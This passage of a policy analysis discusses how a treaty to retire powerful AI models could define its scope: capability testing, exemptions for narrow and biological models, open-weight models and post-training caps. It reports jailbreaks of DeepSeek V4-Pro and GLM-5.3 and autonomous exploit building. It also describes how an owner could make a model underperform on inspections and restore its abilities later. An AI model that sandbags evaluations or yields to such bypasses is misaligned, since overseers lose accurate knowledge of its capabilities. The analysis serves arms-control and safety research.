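A model's low score may be accurate at the time of the test but become outdated after further training. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes that model's relative weakness in hacking and biology partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid the relevant training. This is a sensible precaution for a company that keeps control of its weights, but a state allowed to keep such a model could supply the missing training after inspectors left. A finding that a model is safe should therefore expire after a set period, while a finding that it is dangerous can stand.

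#### The owner's interest in a low rating

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and added safeguards because of the Critical rating, but it released the model two days after announcing it. A high rating may even have been good publicity, since it showed customers how capable the model was. Under a dismantlement agreement, a state would lose a system that received the same rating.

A government could argue for a low rating without falsifying anything. If a state owned Astra and wanted to keep it, its negotiators could cite Irregular's finding on fully hardened targets. They could also argue that one browser and one operating system aren't "many", and that Astra needed a person to point it to the right version of the browser. None of these arguments is absurd. A rival state's negotiators would have just as strong a motive to read the same evidence as support for a high rating.

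Missile experts could use engineering data to settle a dispute over the capabilities of Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile, but nobody has an equivalent method for calculating what an AI model would do with a better harness and another month of post-training.

### Could two powers agree on a list?

The parties would have to agree on which abilities to test before arguing about scores. American developers' lists overlap a good deal. OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry covers helping novices with known threats, and its Critical level covers helping experts create new ones, much like Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2. Astra and Opus 5.5 both fall between the two levels. Both companies also have thresholds for AI that could greatly speed up AI research.

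China's nearest official counterpart is the AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, which state bodies prepare under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, already covered automated cyberattacks, loss of human control, and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The two countries could therefore easily agree on the broad categories for a common list.

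They would have more trouble with the details. Version 2.0 was a broad guide for the whole industry, and it also covered matters such as content that threatens political or social stability, which American negotiators would probably not accept as a reason to retire a model. It graded risk partly by how widely a system is used, which is a poor measure of the risk from a secret system with a few dozen military users. It had no threshold like CB-2 that a tester could apply to a particular model.

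A Chinese document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, is closer to the American policies. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published it in July 2025. It sets red lines that models must not cross and yellow lines that give early warning, and it covers both cyberattacks and biological threats. Technical experts from the two countries could probably combine it with the American policies in a shared draft, though neither government would have to adopt it.

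A bigger problem is that developers wrote their thresholds mainly with criminals, terrorists and runaway models in mind. CB-1 covers help for someone with an undergraduate degree, which would add little for a government that employs virologists. A rival government would worry more about attacks on hardened systems, new weapons, military planning, and AI research that could rebuild what the parties had given up. Astra solved 78% of a set of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, but OpenAI did not find that it had reached even the High level for self-improvement.

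If the parties adopted the developers' biological thresholds unchanged, a line at CB-1 would require retiring even Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic sells as a small, fast model for jobs such as summarising documents. None of the Claude models discussed here, including Opus 5.5, would be retired under a line at CB-2. The parties would therefore need their own thresholds, based on what a model adds to the abilities of a well-funded state.

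### Joint tests, margins and presumptions

The most direct answer to self-interested ratings is to have each side's engineers try to get the listed abilities out of the other side's models. The highest score from any set-up would count, because one success is enough to prove an ability. Testers who want to find danger have a strong incentive to build a good harness and keep trying. The joint American and Soviet measurements of 1988 are a precedent, and the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects could be a small first step towards something similar for AI.

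Visiting testers would need permission to fine-tune the model as well as send it questions. The host could keep the weights on its own machines throughout, and both sides could record a hash of the weights so that the test result applied only to that exact file. But a state could still present a weaker model for testing and keep using a stronger one it had not declared.

Another drawback of cyber tests is that a successful one may show both sides a new way to break into software that millions of people use. OpenAI and Irregular reported the flaws they found to the software's makers, but two intelligence services might prefer to keep such flaws secret. The parties could avoid much of this problem by building their own test targets, though the tests would be less realistic.

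Safety margins partly address the uncertainty about low scores, and both developers already use them. OpenAI tightened security around Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and concluded 25 days later that it had. Anthropic placed both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 between CB-1 and CB-2, but gave Opus 5.5 broader biological safeguards. The parties could write a scope clause that requires retiring models that get only part of the way to a feared ability. The V8 test would suit this because it gives credit for 16 separate steps between reaching the faulty code and running any command the attacker wants.

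It is hard to know how wide a margin should be. METR's highest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is more than twenty times its lowest, and a margin that allowed for that much error would cover many harmless models.

The strongest response to the difficulty of proving that a model lacks a capability is to presume that the model is covered unless its owner shows otherwise. The parties could first use compute to decide which models to presume covered, much as the EU does at 10^25 FLOP. The state that wants to keep a system would then have to prove that it lacks the capability. If the state refused to provide a helpful-only version, or limited inspectors to a weak harness, it would have to give up the model.

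Since nobody can strictly prove that a model lacks an ability, the agreement would have to state in advance how much evidence is enough. For example, it might clear a model for a year if the rival's best team had spent 2,000 hours testing it without getting it past an agreed step. The number of hours would be a political compromise, like the number of inspections in the 1963 test ban talks, but both governments would know before signing what test a model had to pass to be kept.

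Such a rule would probably retire nearly every flagship model, as the parties intended. It would be harsher on specialised systems whose owners, perhaps a hospital or a small firm, couldn't afford months of hostile testing. It would do nothing about a model a state never declared, because inspectors can't test a model they don't know about.

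## Biological models and the exemption for narrow systems

Most AI models that hospitals, carmakers and weather services use have little bearing on the rivalry between two powers. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with about 80,000 women, AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44% without reducing the number of cancers they found. GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, beat the leading European forecasting system on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. It has only 37 million parameters, and it can't write malware or help to design a better AI system. Giving up models like these would deprive patients and farmers of their benefits without making either power safer.

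An exemption for narrow models, meaning those built for one kind of task, seems like an easy part of the scope clause to agree on, except where those models might still cause great harm in their own field. Models of proteins and genomes are the best-studied example.

### The exemptions in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues' draft includes two exemptions. Article IV, paragraph 4, lets the technical body authorise "carveouts" from the training limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its head deems safe, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes. A developer with a carveout may train above the 10^24 FLOP limit under supervision, or can presume that inspectors will approve a run in the band below that limit. The draft gives no test of what counts as safe.

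Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer, but it permits and encourages work on specific applications that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Its examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. American and Chinese auditors could work inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from forbidden research.

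Drug discovery is on the permitted list even though a model that helps design medicines might also help design something harmful. This fits the draft's aim, since nobody expects a model of proteins to become a superintelligence. But both exemptions concern work that supervisors could watch as it happens. Under a dismantlement agreement, the parties would have to judge finished models, and an owner who wanted to keep one could make up a harmless reason for building it.

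### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, offers a more systematic division in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He defines the dangerous class as systems that combine autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling a broad range of tasks and adapting to new ones) and intelligence (performing those tasks well). Developers of systems that lack at least one of the three could qualify for safe harbours from the strictest liability and oversight.

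Aguirre's examples of the least worrying systems have only one of the properties. An auction-bidding bot acts on its own but can only bid, a small language model can talk about almost anything but not very well, and AlphaGo is superb at a single board game. He expects systems with two of the properties to take major effort to manage. He also warns that tools are not inherently safe.

This definition suits an agreement between rivals quite well, because a system with all three properties could shift the balance of power. Its weak point is autonomy, because a developer can make a model far more autonomous without changing its weights, by connecting it to a harness that lets it take actions. If lack of autonomy were enough for an exemption, a government could disconnect the harness before an inspection and reconnect it the next day.

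In Aguirre's scheme, a protein-design model falls in the same category as AlphaGo because it is highly capable, narrow and not autonomous. Unlike AlphaGo, however, it could be used to hurt people.

### What protein and genome models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write each kind of amino acid as a letter. Developers train a protein model by hiding some of the letters in millions of known proteins and having it predict them from the rest. The model learns which combinations occur in nature, and also a good deal about how proteins fold and what they do. ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, works this way. According to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, researchers used it to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with its closest known relative.

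Genome models are trained on DNA. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that protein models learn about the roughly 2% of human DNA that codes for proteins, while genome models also learn about the rest, much of which affects when genes are active. Evo 2, released in February 2025, predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence much as a chatbot predicts the next word. It was trained on more than 9.3 trillion letters from over 128,000 genomes, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*. Biologists can use it to estimate whether a mutation is harmful or to write new sequences. Zakaria (2026) reports in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that researchers have also used generative models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of these viruses worked in the laboratory.

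The developers of both models left some viruses out of the training data to make the published models less useful for creating dangerous ones. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants, and NVIDIA lists this as a safety feature. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open version of ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins. The paper's tests on an older family of protein models suggest that such omissions make a model worse at tasks involving viruses, but that further training can undo the effect.

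These models are small compared with a flagship chatbot but large enough that a compute threshold could cover them. The table's compute figure for ESM3 comes from its developer, and the other compute figures come from the 6-FLOP rule. The table includes xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese protein model from 2023.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Position under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
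| Evo 2, smaller version | 7 billion | 1.0 × 10^23 | Allowed only with advance approval |
| xTrimoPGLM | 100 billion | 6 × 10^23 | Allowed only with advance approval |
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | 1.1 × 10^24 | Banned without a carve-out |
| Evo 2, larger version | 40 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 | Banned without a carve-out |

NVIDIA gave Evo 2's developers access to 2,000 H100 chips. At half their rated 16-bit speed, that many chips could train the larger version in about 26 days.

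### The 2023 order's two limits

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies whose models exceeded either threshold had to report how they protected the weights and how the models performed in safety tests, but they could still build them. The drafters presumably chose the lower number because biological models are much smaller than chatbots and might be dangerous at that size.

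All four models in the table are at or above 10^23, but the smaller version of Evo 2 is so close to this limit that a minor change in how its developers counted would determine whether it falls below. The open version of ESM3 was probably well below the limit. It has 1.4 billion parameters, so it would have needed about 12 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23, roughly fifteen times the number of distinct tokens the developer reports for the largest version.

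A lower compute threshold may not solve the problem. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how well compute tracks capability and risk for biological tools, and warns that a threshold may not identify the risky ones. Zakaria points out that many tools need only modest computing power and openly available data.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California and New York later adopted the 10^26 limit without a lower one for biological models. The EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models would not normally cover a model that writes DNA.

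### Rating tools by their risk

The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed biological tools individually. Their Global Risk Index covers eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of a pathogen's properties. According to Zakaria, who presented the work for RAND Europe, the researchers found 1,131 tools: 890 in the scientific literature, 196 through experts and 45 through a targeted search. They shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities and chose 57 of those for full assessment, to cover a variety of tasks and designs.

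The researchers scored each of the 57 tools for misusable capabilities, maturity and availability. They rated 13 Red (high concern) and 15 Amber (follow-up needed), according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The other 29 needed no immediate action. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lists 1,107 tools in the original total instead of 1,131, but also lists 57 in the final group.

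The researchers picked the 57 tools from among the most advanced, so the share rated Red, nearly a quarter, can't be assumed to hold for all biological tools. A Red rating is also not evidence that anyone could make a weapon with the tool. For instance, how easily a disease spreads depends on many interacting factors, and there is too little good data to train a model that predicts it reliably.

The bigger difficulty with using the index in a scope clause is that it counts availability as part of the risk. A capable model in a closed military laboratory would therefore score lower than the same model on a public website. That makes sense if the worry is a terrorist downloading a tool, but the closed model is the one a rival state would fear.

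The index's 1,131 tools come from 76 countries. Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) are fully open source, and the researchers found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it is to obtain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites another survey in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

RAND is building an observatory to keep the ratings up to date, with a calculator that developers can use to assess their own tools. RAND says the calculator will not function as a safety certificate, though an owner would need something like one to claim an exemption.

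### Four ways to define a narrow model

#### By its training data

A natural way to define a narrow system is by its training data, because a model can't easily learn about things absent from that data. For example, a model trained only on chest X-rays is a chest X-ray model. *AI for Biologists* (2026) lists training data as one of five design elements that each partly set the limits of what a biological model learns.

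But a model trained only on dangerous viruses would be extremely narrow by this definition. Leaving data out of training also doesn't limit a model permanently, because its owner can later train it on whatever was missing. *AI for Biologists* describes how users routinely adapt these models to new tasks with small datasets.

Mixed training data causes a different problem, because the 2023 order's lower limit applied to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text and adds all 771 billion distinct tokens that ESM3's developer reports using. Biological data would make up about 5% of the total, so the lower limit would not apply, even though the model had been trained on everything ESM3 was. As with training compute, inspectors could not determine the mixture from the finished weights.

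#### By its design purpose

The MIRI draft mostly uses this definition when it exempts medical technology or research on specific applications. A purpose is easy to write into a treaty, but an inspector has to judge what the owner intends, as with the purpose test in the Chemical Weapons Convention. All eight categories in the Global Risk Index have legitimate scientific or medical uses, so an exemption for medicine and research could cover all 13 Red tools.

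The exemption could also cover general models. In 2025 Google released MedGemma, an open-weight model for medical text and images, which it made by giving its general-purpose Gemma 3 models further medical training. Google reported that MedGemma kept the general abilities of the originals. The largest version is built on a model with 27 billion parameters that was trained on 14 trillion tokens, using about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. MedGemma is meant for medicine, and Google disclosed how it made the model, but a government could give the same training to a flagship model it had promised to retire and register the result as a medical device.

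#### By the range of tasks it can do

Inspectors could give a model perhaps 200 varied tasks and call it narrow if it passes only a few. This test at least measures the model itself, and it would show that MedGemma is general. The EU defines a general-purpose model in a similar way.

But one task may be enough to make a model dangerous. A system whose only ability is breaking into hardened software would pass one task out of 200. The result also depends on how the parties divide up the tasks. Evo 2 works with DNA, RNA and proteins from every domain of life, which the parties could count as one task or dozens. It would also fail any test written in English.

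An owner could train a general model to fail at tasks outside its declared field and restore the lost abilities later. To rule this out, testers would have to show that the model lacks every ability outside that field. If a rival's team spent 2,000 hours on each of 200 abilities, it would need 400,000 hours, or about 200 years of full-time work for one person. The parties could reduce the work by testing only for abilities they fear, but those tests would assess whether the model is dangerous rather than whether it is narrow.

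#### By the interface its users see

The simplest way to define a narrow system is by the inputs and outputs of the product. Under this definition, a program that accepts only X-rays and returns only a diagnosis counts as a diagnostic tool. Governments would like this approach because an inspector can check a product in minutes without seeing the weights.

This definition is also the easiest to cheat. Suppose a health ministry buys software for sorting hospital records. The staff see a form with a few boxes, but the program behind it sends queries to a general model with 100 billion parameters. The interface is separate from the weights, so an army technician could copy the model file and use it for military planning without the form or any retraining.

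File size would reveal some of these cases. GraphCast's parameters take up only about 75 megabytes, so a 140-gigabyte weather tool would need explaining. Adding a size limit for each exempt field would improve any of the four definitions. The limit would work less well in fields such as driving, where developers have begun to build on large models that handle both images and language, and it would not catch a small model with a dangerous skill.

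### Should the agreement cover biological tools?

A narrow model can still be dangerous, because even one ability can be very harmful. Narrowness is a better guide to strategic importance, since most narrow models could not run a military campaign, manage an economy or rebuild the general systems that the parties had given up. The parties could exempt narrow models by field but refuse the exemption to any system with an ability on an agreed list, such as breaking into hardened software.

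Whether the agreement should cover biological tools depends on its purpose. If it is meant to stop either power from gaining a decisive advantage through AI, there are good reasons not to make the parties retire these tools. Research groups in dozens of countries make them and many are free to download, so two governments that deleted their copies could download many of them again the same day. Retiring the tools would mostly hurt medical researchers. A state that developed biological weapons would also violate the Biological Weapons Convention whether or not it used AI, although that treaty has no inspectors.

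The best argument for covering biological models is that they can work with general systems. Zakaria warns that the risk changes fundamentally when someone connects a biological tool to a general AI that can plan and reason, or builds it into a system that automates repeated design. The Belfer Center also attributes the risk to the combination of frontier models, biological data and manufacturing. This concern is serious, but it is a stronger reason to retire the general system than to retire the tool. A clause could treat the two as one system whenever they operate together, so that a government couldn't keep a flagship model by calling it a laboratory assistant.

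Secret biological models are a harder case, because a government could train one on unpublished data about pathogens and its rival would have no copy to study. The parties could reasonably require each other to declare, but not retire, secret models the size of ESM3 or Evo 2, perhaps using the 10^23 limit from the 2023 order. Smaller secret models would not be covered. The requirement could also exempt tools that only classify or interpret data. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) makes a similar distinction, focusing on tools that help with design, engineering and experimental planning.

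Most of the remaining danger comes from terrorists and other private groups, and a bargain between two governments about their own AI systems is a poor way to deal with them. In August 2026 RAND published nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks, including protecting biological tools and datasets and making weapon materials harder to get, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Governments could adopt these measures without a dismantlement agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) concluded from an exercise about a fictional pandemic that existing security regimes are not equipped for AI-enabled biological threats. That is a reason to negotiate about biology separately, with the many other countries that develop biological tools, and to limit the dismantlement agreement to the systems that made the two powers afraid of each other.

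## Released open-weight models and the exemption for older systems

A government can delete its own flagship models but not DeepSeek-R1, because DeepSeek published the weights in January 2025 and people in many countries have since copied them onto computers that no government has a list of. The same is true of gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI published that August. Training each model took four to five times the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so a dismantlement clause with the same limit would require the parties to retire both, even though nobody can recall the copies.

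A developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, repair safeguards or withdraw the model, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Users can also remove the refusals the developer trained into the model. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got it to comply just by asking again a few times.

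A government could order websites to stop hosting R1 and forbid its ministries to use it, but neither step would affect the copies people already have. If a treaty required both parties to retire R1, both would be in breach from the first day, and either could use that as an excuse to leave at any time. The agreement therefore needs an exemption for published models, but it is difficult to word one that doesn't also exempt secret models.

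### How far public models trail closed ones

The exemption would cover some very capable systems. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026. The model scored 337 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, while the best closed model on the market, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323.

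Raschka measures an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November, and Ergo was 175 days behind in December. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind, so these figures show no steady narrowing of the lag.

Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. In May 2026 it estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, up slightly from the three months it reported in October 2025. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates a lag of 4.4 months using METR's time horizons. Closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means that closed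 models can complete tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can.

AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at cyberattacks, compared with six to ten months for models from most of 2025. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested whether models could attack a simulated company network without help. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network test as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

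CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, but its overall abilities level with those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October, makes that estimate for a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3.

The gap between open and closed models may be larger than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from hosting companies that run open models badly. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release. A government's best system could be one of these unreleased models.

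Even so, a lag of several months leaves little time for diplomacy. If negotiations took a year and developers kept releasing models at the current pace, open-weight models would probably match the leading models the two powers had when talks began. The parties would need to stop new releases early in the talks, which would be unpopular. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

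### Exempting models by date or by name

Laws often treat existing products more leniently than new ones. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act gave developers of general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 another two years to comply. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act mostly exempted existing ones unless their design changed significantly.

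An agreement to halt AI development can exempt every legacy model, as the MIRI draft does, but a dismantlement agreement can't, because every system the parties want to retire is older than the agreement. Its exemption would need an earlier cut-off date, so that only outdated models qualified. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones gives a rough guide to how much earlier. On the index Raschka uses, no closed model released before September 2026 had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro, so in December a cut-off three months back would have exempted little that was stronger than a model anyone could already download. Given the doubts about benchmarks and private models, a cut-off a year or more back would be safer.

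The release date of a published model is easy to check, because thousands of outsiders downloaded it and many kept records. For a secret model, inspectors would have only the owner's records, and the owner could have continued post-training the model after the date in those records. An exemption by date is therefore much safer if it applies only to published weights.

That restriction creates its own loophole, because a government could publish its flagship model's weights just before the cut-off to make the model exempt. Its rival would get the model too, so neither would gain a lead, but every criminal group with enough hardware could also run it. To prevent this, the cut-off should be earlier than the first public hint of negotiations.

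Alternatively, the parties could name the exempt models, as the naval powers did in 1922 with the battleships they could keep. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above their limit. There are more now, but negotiators could still go through the published ones individually.

Public models circulate in many versions. Users compress the weights to fit smaller computers, convert them to other file formats, and fine-tune them for a particular language or trade. Each change gives the file a new hash. Exempting only the original files would outlaw the versions that many ordinary people have on their computers, but exempting R1 "and anything derived from it" would also exempt a secret military version.

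A workable compromise might be to restrict governments, their contractors and large data centres to the original files, and let everyone else use modified versions. Inspectors at a declared data centre could then check each model's hash against the list.

### Exempting models by size or by comparison

The parties could also raise the compute threshold until the public models fell below it. Epoch AI's estimates show the effect this would have. The last column gives each model's score on Epoch's capabilities index.

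| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Published | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | Published | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Published | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Published | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

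A training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would exempt all four published models but require the parties to retire GPT-4, which is much weaker than any of them. It would also exempt any secret model trained with the same amount of compute, and such a model can score within two points of GPT-5, as Kimi K2.5 does. Inspectors could not confirm a finished model's training compute, and this looks like the easiest of the possible exemptions to abuse.

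In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued a rule that controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since refusing to license one would achieve little if the buyer could download a better one.

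The Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation (BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025)). BIS also told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime, so no cases show how they would have decided which of two models was more powerful.

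Rival governments would often argue about whether a secret model was more capable than the public ones, because the answer depends on the task. Open models seem to be further behind in cyberattacks than in general ability, so a secret model could match Kimi K3.1 Pro overall and be months ahead of it at hacking. An owner seeking an exemption could also pick a benchmark on which its model does poorly. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on one test of financial research, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. If a state owned Astra, its negotiators could cite that result as evidence that Astra was no better than a public model.

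The parties could decide exemptions by comparing models one ability at a time. A secret model would be exempt only if it did no better than the best public model on any of the abilities they had agreed were a concern. This is easier than proving that a model lacks an ability, because testers can give both models the same tasks and tools and compare the results. They would still need full access to the secret model, and its owner could have trained it to do badly on the tests.

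An exemption for systems no stronger than the best open-weight model could also expand without a decision by either power. If a French company published a model stronger than any other open one, both powers could keep more of their secret systems. That makes some sense, since retiring those systems would by then achieve less. But a government could deliberately raise the threshold by getting one of its companies to publish a strong model, so this exemption too would need a limit on new releases.

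### The MIRI draft's cap on further training

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using published weights, but they think states can prevent large modifications. Their draft therefore lets legacy models run but caps further training at 10^23 FLOP per run.

For R1, the cap is about 2.5% of the compute that went into the model. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so the cap allows about

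10^23 ÷ (6 × 3.7 × 10^10) ≈ 4.5 × 10^11 tokens

or 450 billion. This is probably too little to turn an old model into a new flagship. DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3, and the draft's figures for the two models differ by about 10^24 FLOP, ten times the cap. Both figures are heavily rounded, though, so the real difference could be much smaller.

The cap leaves plenty of room to train a model in a speciality. If an army trained R1 on 10 billion tokens of records from its own cyber operations, the training would take about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is about 2% of the cap and less than a quarter of the reporting threshold.

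Memory is more of an obstacle than compute. Ordinary training methods need roughly 16 bytes per parameter to hold the weights and the figures used to adjust them. For R1's 671 billion parameters, that comes to about 10,700 gigabytes, more than eight times what the draft allows in an undeclared cluster. Engineers can reduce the memory needed by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones, which often works well enough for a single skill.

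The cap would also become more permissive over time. According to Scher and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. If post-training improved at the same rate, 10^23 FLOP would achieve as much after three years as 2.7 × 10^24 does now. The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research on training methods. Without such restrictions, the parties would have to keep lowering the cap. This would be easier than lowering a limit on existing models, because nobody would have to delete anything.

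### How an exempt model can become more dangerous

Z.ai's recent models show how quickly post-training can change a model. The company released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company said both used the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training".

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete, working cyber exploits without human help. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and compare the model with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in April became the first model they knew of with this ability. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The comparison doesn't show that the two models are equally good, and Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3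 was still well behind the best closed models. But if a treaty had exempted GLM-5.2 in June with no limit on further training, anyone could have legally made the improvements that produced GLM-5.3 by August. Whether the MIRI draft's cap would have prevented this depends on how much compute Z.ai used.

Better tools can make a model more dangerous without further training. The draft's definition of frontier training methods excludes prompting and anything else that leaves the parameters unchanged, so the cap would not apply to better tools. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from October 2026 that used GLM-5.3 to exploit the delay between Firefox's developers publishing a security fix and users receiving it. Attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can respond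 by shipping updates faster, but a treaty could hardly ban the tools.

An exemption also gives a cheating state an innocent explanation. If an intelligence agency's malware looked like the work of a strong AI model, its government could say that the agency had used GLM-5.3. A rival state would then have to show that GLM-5.3 could not have produced the malware, even with the best tools and legal amounts of further training. This becomes harder to show as public models get closer to the frontier.

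### Is it worth retiring a model weaker than a public one?

A government that deletes a secret model no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro loses almost nothing, because it can download Kimi the same day. Meanwhile, its rival's inspectors have used time that they could have spent looking for a flagship model. This is a good argument for exempting systems no stronger than the best public model from the retirement requirement.

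Governments rarely use a model without customizing it. An intelligence agency may have trained its model on classified records and connected it to its own software, and no downloaded model can replace that. Deleting the customized model would not fully remove the agency's advantage, because an agency that keeps the records can use them to train Kimi, and the earlier example shows that this may need only modest computing power. To remove the advantage, the parties would have to restrict what governments may train public models to do, and they would struggle to verify such a restriction on small clusters.

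Critics could also point out that scale matters. At the speed assumed earlier for DeepSeek-V3, 16 H100s generate about 20,000 tokens per second, and 100,000 H100s would generate about 125 million. Large-scale use can also cost a state little. AISI estimates that one 100-million-token run of GLM-5.2 on its simulated network costs $46, so a thousand runs would cost $46,000. But the same chips can run a public model as well as a secret one of the same design, so a limit on chips or on declared uses would address the danger of large-scale use better than deleting weights.

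Both replies identify real dangers, but those dangers are better reasons to control training and hardware than to make a state delete a model with a public equivalent. A stronger reason to retire such a model is that a rival state can't be sure it is no better than the public one. Anyone can download Kimi, test it for months and prepare defences against it, but a secret model's owner controls what outsiders learn about it.

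The parties could therefore exempt only published models and require governments to replace their secret models with published ones. An American agency might refuse to run Chinese weights for fear of hidden behaviour, and in December 2026 the best American alternative, Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi on Raschka's measure. Switching would also take time and money. But a government would lose little else if its secret model was no better than a published one. If a government claimed this but refused to switch, its rival would have good reason to doubt the claim.

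## How much capability a distilled small model keeps

A government that deleted its secret flagship model and switched to published weights could still have a small model trained on the flagship's outputs. Whether its rival should worry depends on how much of the flagship's ability the small model keeps. Experiments since early 2025 answer this fairly clearly for mathematics and programming, but the evidence is thinner and mostly indirect for hacking, biological weapons and other abilities that a rival would fear.

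### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary training, the only right answer is the token that comes next in the text, and every other token counts as equally wrong. A teacher can provide a more informative target, because it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. At each position in the text, the training program compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's and calculates a loss, which it then tries to reduce:

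L = −τ² × Σₐ T(a) × ln S(a)

T(a) and S(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token a, and Σₐ means summing over all tokens in the vocabulary. Both models start with a raw score for each token. To turn these scores into probabilities, the program divides each one by τ, called the temperature, takes the exponential, and scales the results to add up to 1. Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities, so unlikely tokens count for more. The factor τ² keeps the training adjustments at roughly the same size as τ changes. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a temperature of 1 produced the best students.

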